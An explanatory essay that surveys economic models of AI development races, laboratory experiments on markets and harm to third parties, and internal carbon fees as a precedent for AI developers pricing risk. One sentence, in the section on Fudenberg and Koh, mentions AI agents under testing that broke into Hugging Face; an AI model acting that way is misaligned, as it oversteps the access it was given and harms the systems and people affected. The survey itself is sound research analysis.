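*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) began the formal study of AI races. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the teams' enmity, so when e is 1, losing to a rival whose AI works is as bad as a disaster.

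Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, both for this case and for teams that know more.

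| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams and more enmity both raise the risk. To their surprise, information about rivals raises it too, because a leading team that can see a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners. Later work is more favorable to openness. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a finding that revealing capabilities publicly reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

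All the teams in this model choose at the same time, so none can influence the others by going first. Suppose instead that there are two teams, e and μ are both 1, neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and one team can publicly commit to complete safety. The other team would then be so likely to win that it could be more cautious, and its best level of safety would rise from 0.5 to about 0.82. The chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 12%. Even the committed team would benefit, with its expected payoff rising from 0.25 to 0.33. However, once the rival had settled on 0.82, the committed team would do best by breaking its promise and secretly cutting its own safety to about 0.70.

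Teams could also agree to share the winnings, which reduces enmity directly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that if firms agree to share before there is a clear leader, they can in theory reach complete safety and all be better off. In the table's last row, where five teams know nothing about their capabilities, the chance of disaster is 80% and each team's expected payoff is 0.04. If every loser received 80% as much as the winner, all five would choose complete safety, and each team's expected payoff would rise to 0.2.

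In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above the human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

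Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, winning has a positive expected value despite the risk, and extra resources make disaster less likely because firms spend some of them on safety. Above a critical number of firms, winning has a negative expected value, and extra resources make disaster more likely. Firms still race in that case because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win, as Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

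This model also supports unilateral restraint if, as in the example of the two teams, the commitment is credible. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm can make such a commitment to move more slowly and spend more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

A careful developer might instead try to stay ahead so that it can put more resources into safety. Jensen and colleagues find some support for this in a model where developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because that developer can win easily while still devoting a lot of computing power to safety. Subsidizing a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually helps as well. But if it is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy often makes disaster more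 likely. When safety comes at the expense of performance, developers with similar capabilities have the most reason to skimp on it, so a careful developer that gave up a large lead could make the race more dangerous.

### What one developer's slowdown achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between one developer slowing down and all of them doing so. In its model, three developers go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Going more slowly gives safety research more time. A catastrophe at any of the three would wipe out all of them, while a head start improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize.

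A developer's hurdle is the reduction in risk that would persuade it to accept one more month of delay. Gan measures risk as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. If a common rule sets the same research share for everyone, the hurdle is r, the rate at which the companies discount later profits, or 0.25% a month. For N developers racing one another, the hurdle is

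Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where π is the prize's share of what the whole industry stands to gain, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning it. The first term is N times as large as under the common rule because a catastrophe would destroy all N companies and each counts only its own loss. The second term is the appeal of taking the prize from rivals. With three developers, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the racing hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A racing developer therefore rejects any month of delay that would reduce risk by less than that, while the common rule would accept a month that reduced it by a thirty-third as much.

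| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each developer counts all the risk its own research adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Removing the prize for speed first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If developers instead start by counting all the risk they add, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the prize afterward closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the prize closes 65% of the gap. The order matters because a developer that counts only a third of the risk responds three times as strongly to any gain from speed, including the prize.

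In the second row, the developers come closest to internalizing risk. This is encouraging, but it requires all three companies to do so, and it covers only their own losses because Gan leaves out harm to everyone else. Even the common rule maximizes the developers' joint payoff, so a rule that counted the public's losses might be stricter.

If only one developer adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This achieves 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Most of this smaller reduction comes from the developer's own slowdown, since by Gan's formulas the chance would be about 61% if the rivals did not react. The rivals' response adds a little to the reduction, so leakage is negative here, but it can also be positive. For small changes, Gan finds that rivals slow down if the prize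 is large compared with what each company would keep without it, and speed up if the prize is comparatively small.

Requiring developers to put more of their computing into safety also has a limited effect. If every developer had to put in 25% instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6% under racing and 4.1% under a common rule. Racing developers would respond to the extra safety by raising capability research to 75% of their computing. Gan therefore does not expect the race to slow under the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

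Gan also considers an idealized form of open source, in which every developer immediately publishes its findings about capabilities. No developer can then gain a lead by moving faster. Each developer's research also advances all the others, so each bears the full risk of what it adds. The developers therefore slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some findings private, which would bring back part of the race. Foreign rivals could also read whatever they published.

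The direction of Gan's results is more believable than their size, because the inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing developers would spend 50% of their computing on capability research. If the chance of catastrophe under racing is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. Removing the prize then closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second.

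### When selfish rivals slow down anyway

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this description, arguing that racing is riskier and less beneficial than its supporters think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when this effect on opponents is strong enough for two firms that care only about profit to slow down without government intervention.

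In this model, each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and in society's preparations, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or rises as that firm moves further past the threshold. Pacing means staying exactly at the threshold.

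A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at the lower rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value as the actual, changing risk does. The table uses Fudenberg and Koh's example of α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | What can last | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing | Profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 when both firms race, which outweighs the danger |
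| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Both firms prefer pacing, but neither gains by slowing down if the other will always race |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing | By slowing down, the leader gives up (1 − g)α = 1 in growth but avoids a greater danger, even if its rival keeps racing |

In the middle region, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader slows down, lets its rival catch up and then has to race again, ending up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced all along. If the rival were willing to pace after catching up, the same slowdown would lead to a permanently safe arrangement that left both firms better off. The firms can sustain this arrangement with a grim trigger strategy, in which each paces as long as the other does and races forever after any departure.

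Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research advances quickly, when the danger is greater and when firms care more about future profits. But if capability is already far above the safety threshold, the leader may prefer to keep racing because safety would take too long to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh's model includes only the loss of the firms' own profits, and they add that pacing would be easier if firms also counted any of the harm to society.

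Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Suppose a firm can develop a model internally for a time L before deploying it where its rival can see it. A firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival finds out, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. In the middle region, pacing therefore lasts only if L is short enough. For example, if the hazard is constant above the threshold and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, the longest L that pacing can survive is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. In the top region, pacing can survive any L.

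Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could let an outside evaluator track their internal research, so that rivals would learn of a departure sooner. A developer could arrange this without a new law. This part of their economic model assumes that an internal AI system poses no danger until the firm deploys it, which is a weakness because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

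### Racing toward an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, which first appeared in December 2025, two rivals each decide whether to deploy AGI first. Tan calls them sovereign agents, mainly meaning the United States and China, but the same payoffs could apply to two companies.

Deploying costs I. With probability p, the AGI is safe and brings its owner V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each side D, whoever caused it. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

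- going first: pV − (1 − p)D − I
- going second: −(1 − p)D

The loss from the catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I/p, however large D is.

For example, let I be $10 billion, p be 80% and D be $1 trillion. Each side would rather go first if AGI is worth more than $12.5 billion, but can expect to profit from going first only if AGI is worth more than $262.5 billion. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. If AGI is worth $100 billion, the side that goes first expects to lose $130 billion, but it does so anyway because it would expect to lose $200 billion by going second. Doubling D to $2 trillion raises the top of the range to $512.5 billion and leaves the bottom unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the range without discouraging either side from racing.

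Concern for safety can make matters worse. Suppose one side thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 80% but its rival's with probability only 70%. Going first then has an extra benefit of 10% of D, or $100 billion, which Tan calls the saviour premium. This side would deploy first even if AGI had no commercial value. The reasoning matches the leakage example, because the rival's 30% chance of catastrophe is 1.5 times this side's 20%. Tan also assumes, in effect, that leakage is complete, so the rival will certainly deploy if this side does not. Both sides may believe they are the safer one, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

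One of Tan's remedies is a large deposit that a developer would lose if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2D, or $2 trillion in the example, to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both sides together. Tan accepts that no company or government could post enough to cover a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployment.

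The other remedy is to share the prize. The side that went second would have to receive about 49% of the prize to match the effect of the full deposit. This is hard for one developer to achieve alone, because if only one side promised to give away half of its winnings, its rival would still prefer to go first whenever AGI was worth more than $25 billion, up from $12.5 billion without the promise.

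The cancellation assumes that the only alternative to going first is for the rival to deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment. But both sides could wait. They would prefer that to losing $130 billion or more, and the extra time for safety research would raise p. Tan allows that reliable monitoring could make waiting possible while the rival is clearly far from ready. But a side that saw the other about to succeed might then rush out an unsafe system.

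### Why the models disagree

Fudenberg and Koh find that enough danger stops a race, while Tan finds that danger makes no difference. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) helps to explain why these results differ. In its model, two firms can each deploy an AI product now or test it further and decide later. Deploying first wins a larger share of the market but shows the rival whether the technology is safe. If the advantage of being first is strong, both firms may deploy too early. If testing is unreliable and the two products are similar, each firm may instead wait for the other to take the risk, so that fewer deploy than would maximize their joint profits. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from deploying too early to waiting too long, and eventually neither deploys before testing further.

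Danger has this effect in the model by Choi and colleagues because each firm is liable only for the harm its own product does, and can avoid that liability by waiting or limit it by withdrawing an unsafe product. In Tan's model, waiting does not protect a player, because a catastrophe caused by its rival would hurt it as much as one it caused itself. The model by Choi and colleagues is more realistic for accidents that a company can survive and pay for. Tan's treatment of losses is more realistic for a catastrophe that would destroy the company whoever caused it, although the assumption that the rival will not wait may still be wrong.

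| Model | What rivals do if one developer holds back | What makes restraint possible |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Nothing, as all choose at once | Few teams, low enmity |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Slow down, if the commitment is credible | Few firms, binding commitments |
| Gan | Slow down partly | A common rule, or immediate publication of all findings |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Slow down too, if the danger is great enough and they expect the restraint to last | Quick detection of cheating, fast progress on safety |
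| Tan | Deploy first | Very large deposits, or nearly equal sharing of the prize |
| Choi and colleagues | Deploy to gain customers, or wait to learn | A small advantage from being first, or high risk |

The chance of catastrophe also depends heavily on the value of coming first. Tan's main results assume that the winner takes everything. In Gan's model, a developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. Making a head start half as decisive cuts the chance of catastrophe under racing from 75% to 49%, and making it twice as decisive raises it to 81%. Nobody knows how decisive a lead in AI will be. Customers can switch to a better model when one appears, which suggests that the winner would not take everything. But a developer whose models speed up its own research might pull steadily further ahead.

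These assumptions determine whether a developer's concern for the public helps. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that counts harm to the public has more to lose from a disaster, which makes pacing easier to sustain. In Tan's model, the same concern increases D, which cancels out and so has no effect. If the developer also believes that its rivals are less careful, it has a stronger reason to race. Two developers who care equally about the public could therefore do opposite things because they expect different behavior from their rivals.

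The race models cover how fast developers do research and when they deploy. None includes a price per token or a list of approved customers, so they are little help in judging whether a surcharge or gated access would survive competition. That depends mainly on leakage, which depends on how customers and rival sellers respond when one seller charges more to avoid harming other people.

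## Laboratory experiments on markets, competition and harm to third parties

Economists have studied these responses in laboratory markets. Participants trade or compete for real money, rarely more than about $25, and some of their choices harm a person or animal outside the deal. Experimenters randomly assign participants to conditions so they can compare how people make the same choice with and without a market.

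### Ten euros or a mouse

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered money to participants in Bonn if they let a mouse be killed. Some participants chose alone between receiving €10 and saving the mouse. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20, and if they agreed, the mouse was killed. Participants first watched a video of mice suffocating in gas. The mice in the experiment really were killed, but they were surplus laboratory animals already due to die, and the experimenters bought and looked after the ones that participants spared.

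Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) report in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* that 46.0% of the participants who decided alone (57 of 124) took the €10. In the market, 72.2% of sellers (26 of 36) accepted €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower people's moral values. If so, a developer might care less about harming outsiders simply because it sells in a market.

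But the people who decided alone chose only once, while the pairs bargained for ten rounds, and Falk and Szech used each seller's lowest price across all ten. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir tested whether repetition explained the gap. They gave students in Zurich a choice between up to 20 Swiss francs and a 60-franc donation (about $65), enough to pay for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. In the market version, pairs had three minutes to agree on how to split the 20 francs, and any agreement canceled the donation. In the other version, one member of each pair decided alone which splits to accept. Some participants played one round and others played ten. In the ten-round sessions, only one randomly drawn round counted. The table shows how many would cancel the donation for 10 francs or less.

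| | One round | Ten rounds, by each person's lowest price | Ten rounds, by each person's median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

Comparing one round of deciding alone with ten rounds in a market reproduces Falk and Szech's gap, but the market makes little difference when the number of rounds is the same. Each group had only about 100 people, so the one-round results are consistent with a market effect of up to about 14 percentage points in either direction. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir therefore claim only that neither experiment shows that markets erode morals, not that markets never do.

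The effect of repetition came from people whose price changed between rounds. Of the 98 people who decided alone for ten rounds, 41 named the same price every time, and 41.5% of them would take 10 francs or less, almost the same share as in the single round. Among the other 57, the share was 89.5% in their most selfish round and 42.1% in their most generous. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir suggest that people may treat one good choice as permission for a worse one later.

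A frontier developer also makes a new decision about risk with each model and customer. For most kinds of harm, its average conduct matters most, but a single lapse could cause a catastrophe. The column of lowest prices is therefore more worrying for AI.

### Sellers with a cleaner product

Participants in these experiments could avoid doing harm only by giving up the deal. A developer can also sell a safer product at a higher price. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, created a laboratory market with this option. Sellers could make a product cheaply and harm a third party, or make a version that cost more but reduced the harm. In Switzerland, many buyers and sellers consistently preferred the less harmful version, and buyers paid more for it. In an earlier version of the paper, Bartling and Weber (2013) reported that this behavior generally persisted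 when sellers faced more competition and when buyers had less information.

In the leakage formula, s was less than 1 because some buyers stayed with sellers who charged more to avoid harm. A 2019 experiment by some of the same researchers again found substantial responsible behavior, according to *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in FORRT's catalog of replications. Whether the harm was concentrated or spread out made only a slight difference. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where each sale spreads a tiny expected loss over many people.

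Buyers' willingness to pay also depends on their means. When Bartling, Valero and Weber raised consumers' incomes in a similar market, a larger share of purchases was socially responsible. A developer might therefore find it easier to pass on the cost of safety to a profitable bank than to a struggling start-up.

When buyers have no less harmful product to choose, prices may reveal little about how much sellers care about third parties. *Where to look for the morals in markets?* (Sutter, Huber and colleagues, 2019) compared markets in which trade harmed third parties with markets in which it did not. People traded less when trade did harm, but prices depended mostly on how the market was set up. By analogy, an AI developer's concern for third parties might show more in which customers it turns away than in what it charges the rest.

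### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

A seller in a large market can argue that refusing a sale makes no difference. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) found in *Morals in multi-unit markets* that people were more willing to ignore harm to outsiders when their own trading had little effect on the total amount sold. The argument is correct if rivals make every sale the seller refuses (complete leakage) and their product is equally harmful, but people may also use it when leakage is only partial.

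Whether people excuse a selfish act on the grounds that someone else would otherwise do it seems to depend on social norms. In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, a 2017 working paper, participants did not use this excuse when a social norm condemned the act. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else would otherwise do the same. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) are more cautious, describing the data as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

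Nearly everyone agrees that an AI company should refuse to help a customer build a biological weapon, but there is much less agreement about whether training a more capable model is wrong. If the laboratory pattern holds, developers will find the excuse more tempting when deciding how fast to advance than when deciding whether to answer an obviously dangerous request.

### Forty-five tests of one question

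Because the result of any single experiment might depend on its design, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited independent teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behavior. They drew designs at random from 95 submissions and ran 45 of them, with 18,123 participants in total, about 400 per design.

In one design, participants earned 10 pence for each puzzle they said they had solved. In the competitive version, they earned another 70 pence for reporting more than a rival, which gave them another reason to lie. In another design, participants competed for a £10 prize at a dull computer task and then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity. Competing could change their mood or values, but keeping more of the 50 pence did not help them win the prize.

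On average, competition made behavior worse by 0.086 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.144. This effect is small; if behavior followed a bell curve, the average participant under competition would rank at about the 47th percentile of those without it. The gap in Falk and Szech's experiment is about 0.6 standard deviations, or seven times as large.

Results differed between designs much more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the average effect. If the true effects are also assumed to follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in roughly three designs out of ten. Among the half of the designs that the teams themselves rated higher for quality, competition had no clear effect in either direction.

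Applying the average directly to AI companies would be a mistake, because about half of the designs (23 of 45) measured cheating or deception, and only some rewarded participants for behaving badly, as a race between AI developers can. Huber and colleagues did not find clear evidence that such rewards made the effect larger, but they had too few designs to detect most such differences.

### Participants who play racing companies

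Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a situation closer to that of AI developers. They paired people online as rival companies competing for "technological supremacy", although the instructions did not mention AI. Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development for their companies. Safe development moved a company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and paid a few pence more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won £2, or the two split it if they were level. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of its choices that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending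 on the group.

The table gives a player's expected earnings in a race of nine rounds (the average length under these rules) and how often participants chose unsafe development after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe choice against an always-safe rival | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £1.22 | £2.18 | 64.0% |
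| 60% | £1.18 | £0.54 | £2.06 | 55.8% |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.14 | £1.99 | 56.4% |

At the two higher levels of risk, two players who always chose unsafe development would expect to earn less than half as much as two careful players. Participants still chose unsafe development more than half the time. They had an incentive to do so, because a single unsafe choice beats a careful rival and raises the player's expected earnings by more than two-thirds.

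Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People did choose unsafe development more often at 10%, a level the researchers added later.

Their other findings come from exploratory analysis. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The link was weaker in an analysis that allowed some pairs to be more aggressive than others throughout, so it may partly reflect differences between pairs rather than copying. To the extent that players do copy each other, safe choices can spread too, as they do when firms pace each other in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

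The title's claim about falling behind has less support. In the most detailed analysis, being ahead made a player safer only if both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. Even that result was barely significant in one version and not significant in another.

The experiment also has no externality, because a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. It therefore tests whether competition makes people careless with their own money. Players often were careless, which is a bad sign for any plan that relies on developers' fear of their own losses, though losing £2 is far less serious than losing a company.

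Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% (GPT-5-nano) to 83% (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite), with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Some models may not have followed the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that Pham and colleagues checked in detail, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. These results are weak evidence about how a company's executives would choose.

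### From a few francs to a catastrophe

In the mouse and leprosy experiments, the harm was certain once participants took the money. An AI company's next sale will almost certainly harm nobody, which probably makes the risk easier to ignore. Harm was uncertain in the racing experiment, and people reacted little to large changes in the odds. However, the maximum risk in that experiment was 60%, which is 6,000 times the 1 in 10,000 yearly chance in the earlier examples. Nobody has shown how people in a market treat a probability that small.

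However, executives might take more care over a million deaths than students take over one operation, especially if they could die too. Laboratory experiments cannot test this with real stakes.

The cost of restraint also differs. Canceling the donation took 60 francs from a patient to give a pair of students 20, so the harm was three times the gain. About four in ten students would still accept an even split or less. For the $300 million safeguard in the earlier example, the harm prevented is only 1.7 times the cost, so by this comparison developers have a weaker moral reason to pay than the students had. But executives spend shareholders' money instead of their own, which might make them more generous or give them an excuse not to be. Trials inside organizations, such as Yale University's carbon charge, can test how managers respond when the money comes from a budget.

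The most important difference between these experiments and the AI market is that responsible sellers in a laboratory do not go out of business. In the study of consumers' incomes, each market had the same six firms, six consumers and six third parties for all 30 rounds (AEA RCT Registry, *The Causal Effect of Income Growth on Consumer Social Responsibility*). An AI developer that loses customers has less money to train its next model, and its investors may replace its managers. Competition could therefore shift the market toward less careful companies even if nobody's values changed. Responsible products survive competition in the laboratory, which is evidence about what buyers and sellers want but does not show whether a company that acts on those wishes can keep up with its rivals for years.

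## Companies that charged themselves for carbon

Many companies have voluntarily put a price on their own carbon emissions, which is the closest precedent for an AI developer charging itself for risk. BP started an internal market in emission permits in 1998. By 2024, 1,753 companies in 56 countries reported using an internal carbon price, up from 927 in 2021, according to Patch, BCG and Oxford Net Zero's *Guidelines for setting a net zero-aligned internal carbon price* (2025). Far fewer make anyone pay that price. Under 600 companies told CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data from businesses, that they charged a fee in 2024, according to *Microsoft, Autodesk and SwissRe among companies with highest internal carbon fees*, an article on the sustainability news site Trellis.

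### Shadow prices and internal fees

A shadow price is an amount per ton of emissions that planners add to the cost of each option when they compare investments. For example, a factory that needs new heating might choose between a gas boiler that would cost $1 million over its lifetime and emit 5,000 tons of carbon dioxide, and a heat pump that would cost $1.2 million and emit 1,000 tons. At a shadow price of $60 a ton, the boiler counts as $1.3 million and the heat pump as $1.26 million, so the planners choose the heat pump. At $25 a ton, the boiler still looks cheaper. Nobody pays the shadow price, and it has no effect on equipment that is already running.

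An internal fee takes real money out of a division's budget, usually in four steps:

1. The company estimates each division's emissions for the year, including those from fuel, electricity and travel.
2. It multiplies each total by a fee per ton.
3. Each division pays the result as an operating cost, as WBCSD's *Integrating climate with financials* describes, so its manager has less to spend on other things.
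4. A central fund spends the money, for example on clean electricity, or returns it to the divisions that emitted least.

The third step does not make the company as a whole poorer, because it only moves money between the company's own accounts. Shareholders bear a cost when a manager picks a cleaner but more expensive option, or when the fund spends money the company would otherwise have kept.

Shadow prices seem to change few decisions. Patch, BCG and Oxford Net Zero report that most development banks use them, but that they have materially affected fewer than 5% of investment proposals. Oil and gas companies have used them mainly to test how sensitive a project's value is to carbon prices, with little visible effect on where they invest. Patch has an interest in how shadow prices compare with real fees, since it arranges purchases of carbon credits and benefits when companies collect fees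 and spend them.

### Twenty buildings at Yale

Yale University tested internal carbon charges from December 2015 to May 2016 by dividing 20 campus buildings among four schemes. In one scheme, staff learned how much energy their building used and what they would owe under a carbon tax, but no money changed hands, according to Building Design+Construction's *Yale launches carbon charge pilot program with 20 ‘living laboratories’*. The other three schemes used money in different ways. The researchers concluded that pricing carbon reduced energy use, according to the Electrochemical Society's *To Cut Power Use, Put a Price Tag on Carbon*.

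This is better evidence than most companies can offer, because Yale could compare buildings with and without a real charge over the same months. But each scheme had only about five buildings, so one faulty boiler or busy laboratory could have shifted a group's average. The trial suggests that managers respond to a charge, but it is too small to show reliably how much or which scheme works best.

Yale then extended the charge across its campus. Yale Daily News (2017) reported that by late 2017, units whose buildings polluted more than the university average paid $40 per metric ton, and units that beat the average received money. If the average is 1,000 tons and the charge applies only to the difference, a unit that emits 1,200 tons pays $8,000 and one that emits 800 tons receives $8,000. Each unit gains about $40 by cutting another ton, and the university collects nothing overall.

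An AI company could charge its research teams in the same way. Managers might accept the charge more easily if careful teams got the money back, but the company's total research budget would then stay the same.

### Microsoft's fee and its data centers

Microsoft has charged its divisions for carbon since July 2012. The fee first covered the fuel the company burned, the electricity it bought and its employees' business flights. In 2020, Microsoft extended it to the remaining emissions from its suppliers and from customers' use of its products.

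In the early years of its carbon fee, Microsoft set the fee by dividing the cost of its planned environmental projects by its expected emissions. If the projects cost $60 million and the company expected to emit 10 million tons, the fee would be $6 per ton. This method raises enough money for the projects, but it doesn't measure harm. If expected emissions doubled and the projects stayed the same, the fee would fall to $3 per ton.

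Microsoft's carbon fee was $6–7 a ton in 2014, according to Trellis. Trellis' *Microsoft doubles carbon fee as it doubles down on ambition* reported that the company doubled the fee after seven years. In 2022, Microsoft said it had redesigned the fee to match the cost of cutting emissions and would raise it faster through 2030. In a more recent article on a survey by Carbon Capital Lab, a research and advisory firm, Trellis put the fee at $100 a ton for business travel and $15 for everything else.

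UNFCCC's *Microsoft Global Carbon Fee*, a page from the United Nations climate body, reports that the money bought more than 10 billion kilowatt-hours of green power, cut emissions by 7.5 million tons and saved more than $10 million a year. These figures match those in a white paper by Microsoft itself. They do not show what the company would have done without a fee, and it might still have made the changes that saved money.

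Microsoft's emissions have grown by more than half since 2020. The table uses figures from Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), which follow the standard international accounting rules.

| Year to June | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 | Change since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total emissions (million tons) | 13.1 | 16.7 | 21.1 | +62% |
| Emissions from buildings, servers and other capital goods (million tons) | 3.4 | 6.3 | 9.0 | +163% |
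| Electricity use (billion kilowatt-hours) | 10.8 | 29.8 | 37.0 | +244% |
| Revenue ($ billion) | 143 | 245 | 282 | +97% |
| Emissions per $1 million of revenue (tons) | 91 | 68 | 75 | −18% |

Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026), using slightly different rules, puts the latest yearly increase at 25% and attributes it mainly to new data centers and a change in how the company buys clean power. Microsoft had been buying certificates from existing wind and solar plants, which let it count ordinary grid electricity as clean without adding new clean power. S&P Global (2026) reports that critics had long called this greenwashing. When Microsoft stopped, its reported emissions from electricity rose from 0.3 million to 2.7 million tons in a year.

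Another method leaves out certificates and clean-power contracts and uses the average emissions of the local grids. By this method, Microsoft's total rose by only about 15% in the latest year, but by about 80% since 2020. The method is too harsh in one respect, because it gives the company no credit for new wind and solar plants that its contracts helped to finance. Microsoft estimates that it would have emitted 34 million tons in 2025 without its clean electricity purchases and three other measures, but this estimate doesn't isolate the fee's effect.

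The fee was probably too small to affect how many data centers Microsoft built. At 75 tons per $1 million of revenue, a fee of $15 per ton comes to about $1,100, or 0.1% of revenue. It might have influenced how the company powered them, but that incentive was also weak. A gas-fired plant emits very roughly 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour, so the fee would add about $6 per megawatt-hour. A fee of $185 per ton would add about $74, which could easily change the company's choice of power source. Microsoft is developing at least two data centers that will run on natural gas, in Texas and West Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026).

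### How the prices compare with the harm

The social cost of carbon estimates the damage from one more ton of emissions, so it is the Pigouvian price for carbon. CDP's *Nearly half of world's biggest companies factoring cost of carbon into business* reported a median internal price of $25 a ton in 2020. FCLTGlobal's *Ahead of the Curve* later found that only 18% of companies in a global stock index used an internal price, and that their median price was $49. CDP's "nearly half" is higher partly because it covers the 500 largest companies and includes those that only planned to adopt a price within two years.

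| | Dollars per ton |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's fee on most emissions | 15 |
| Median internal price in 2020 (CDP) | 25 |
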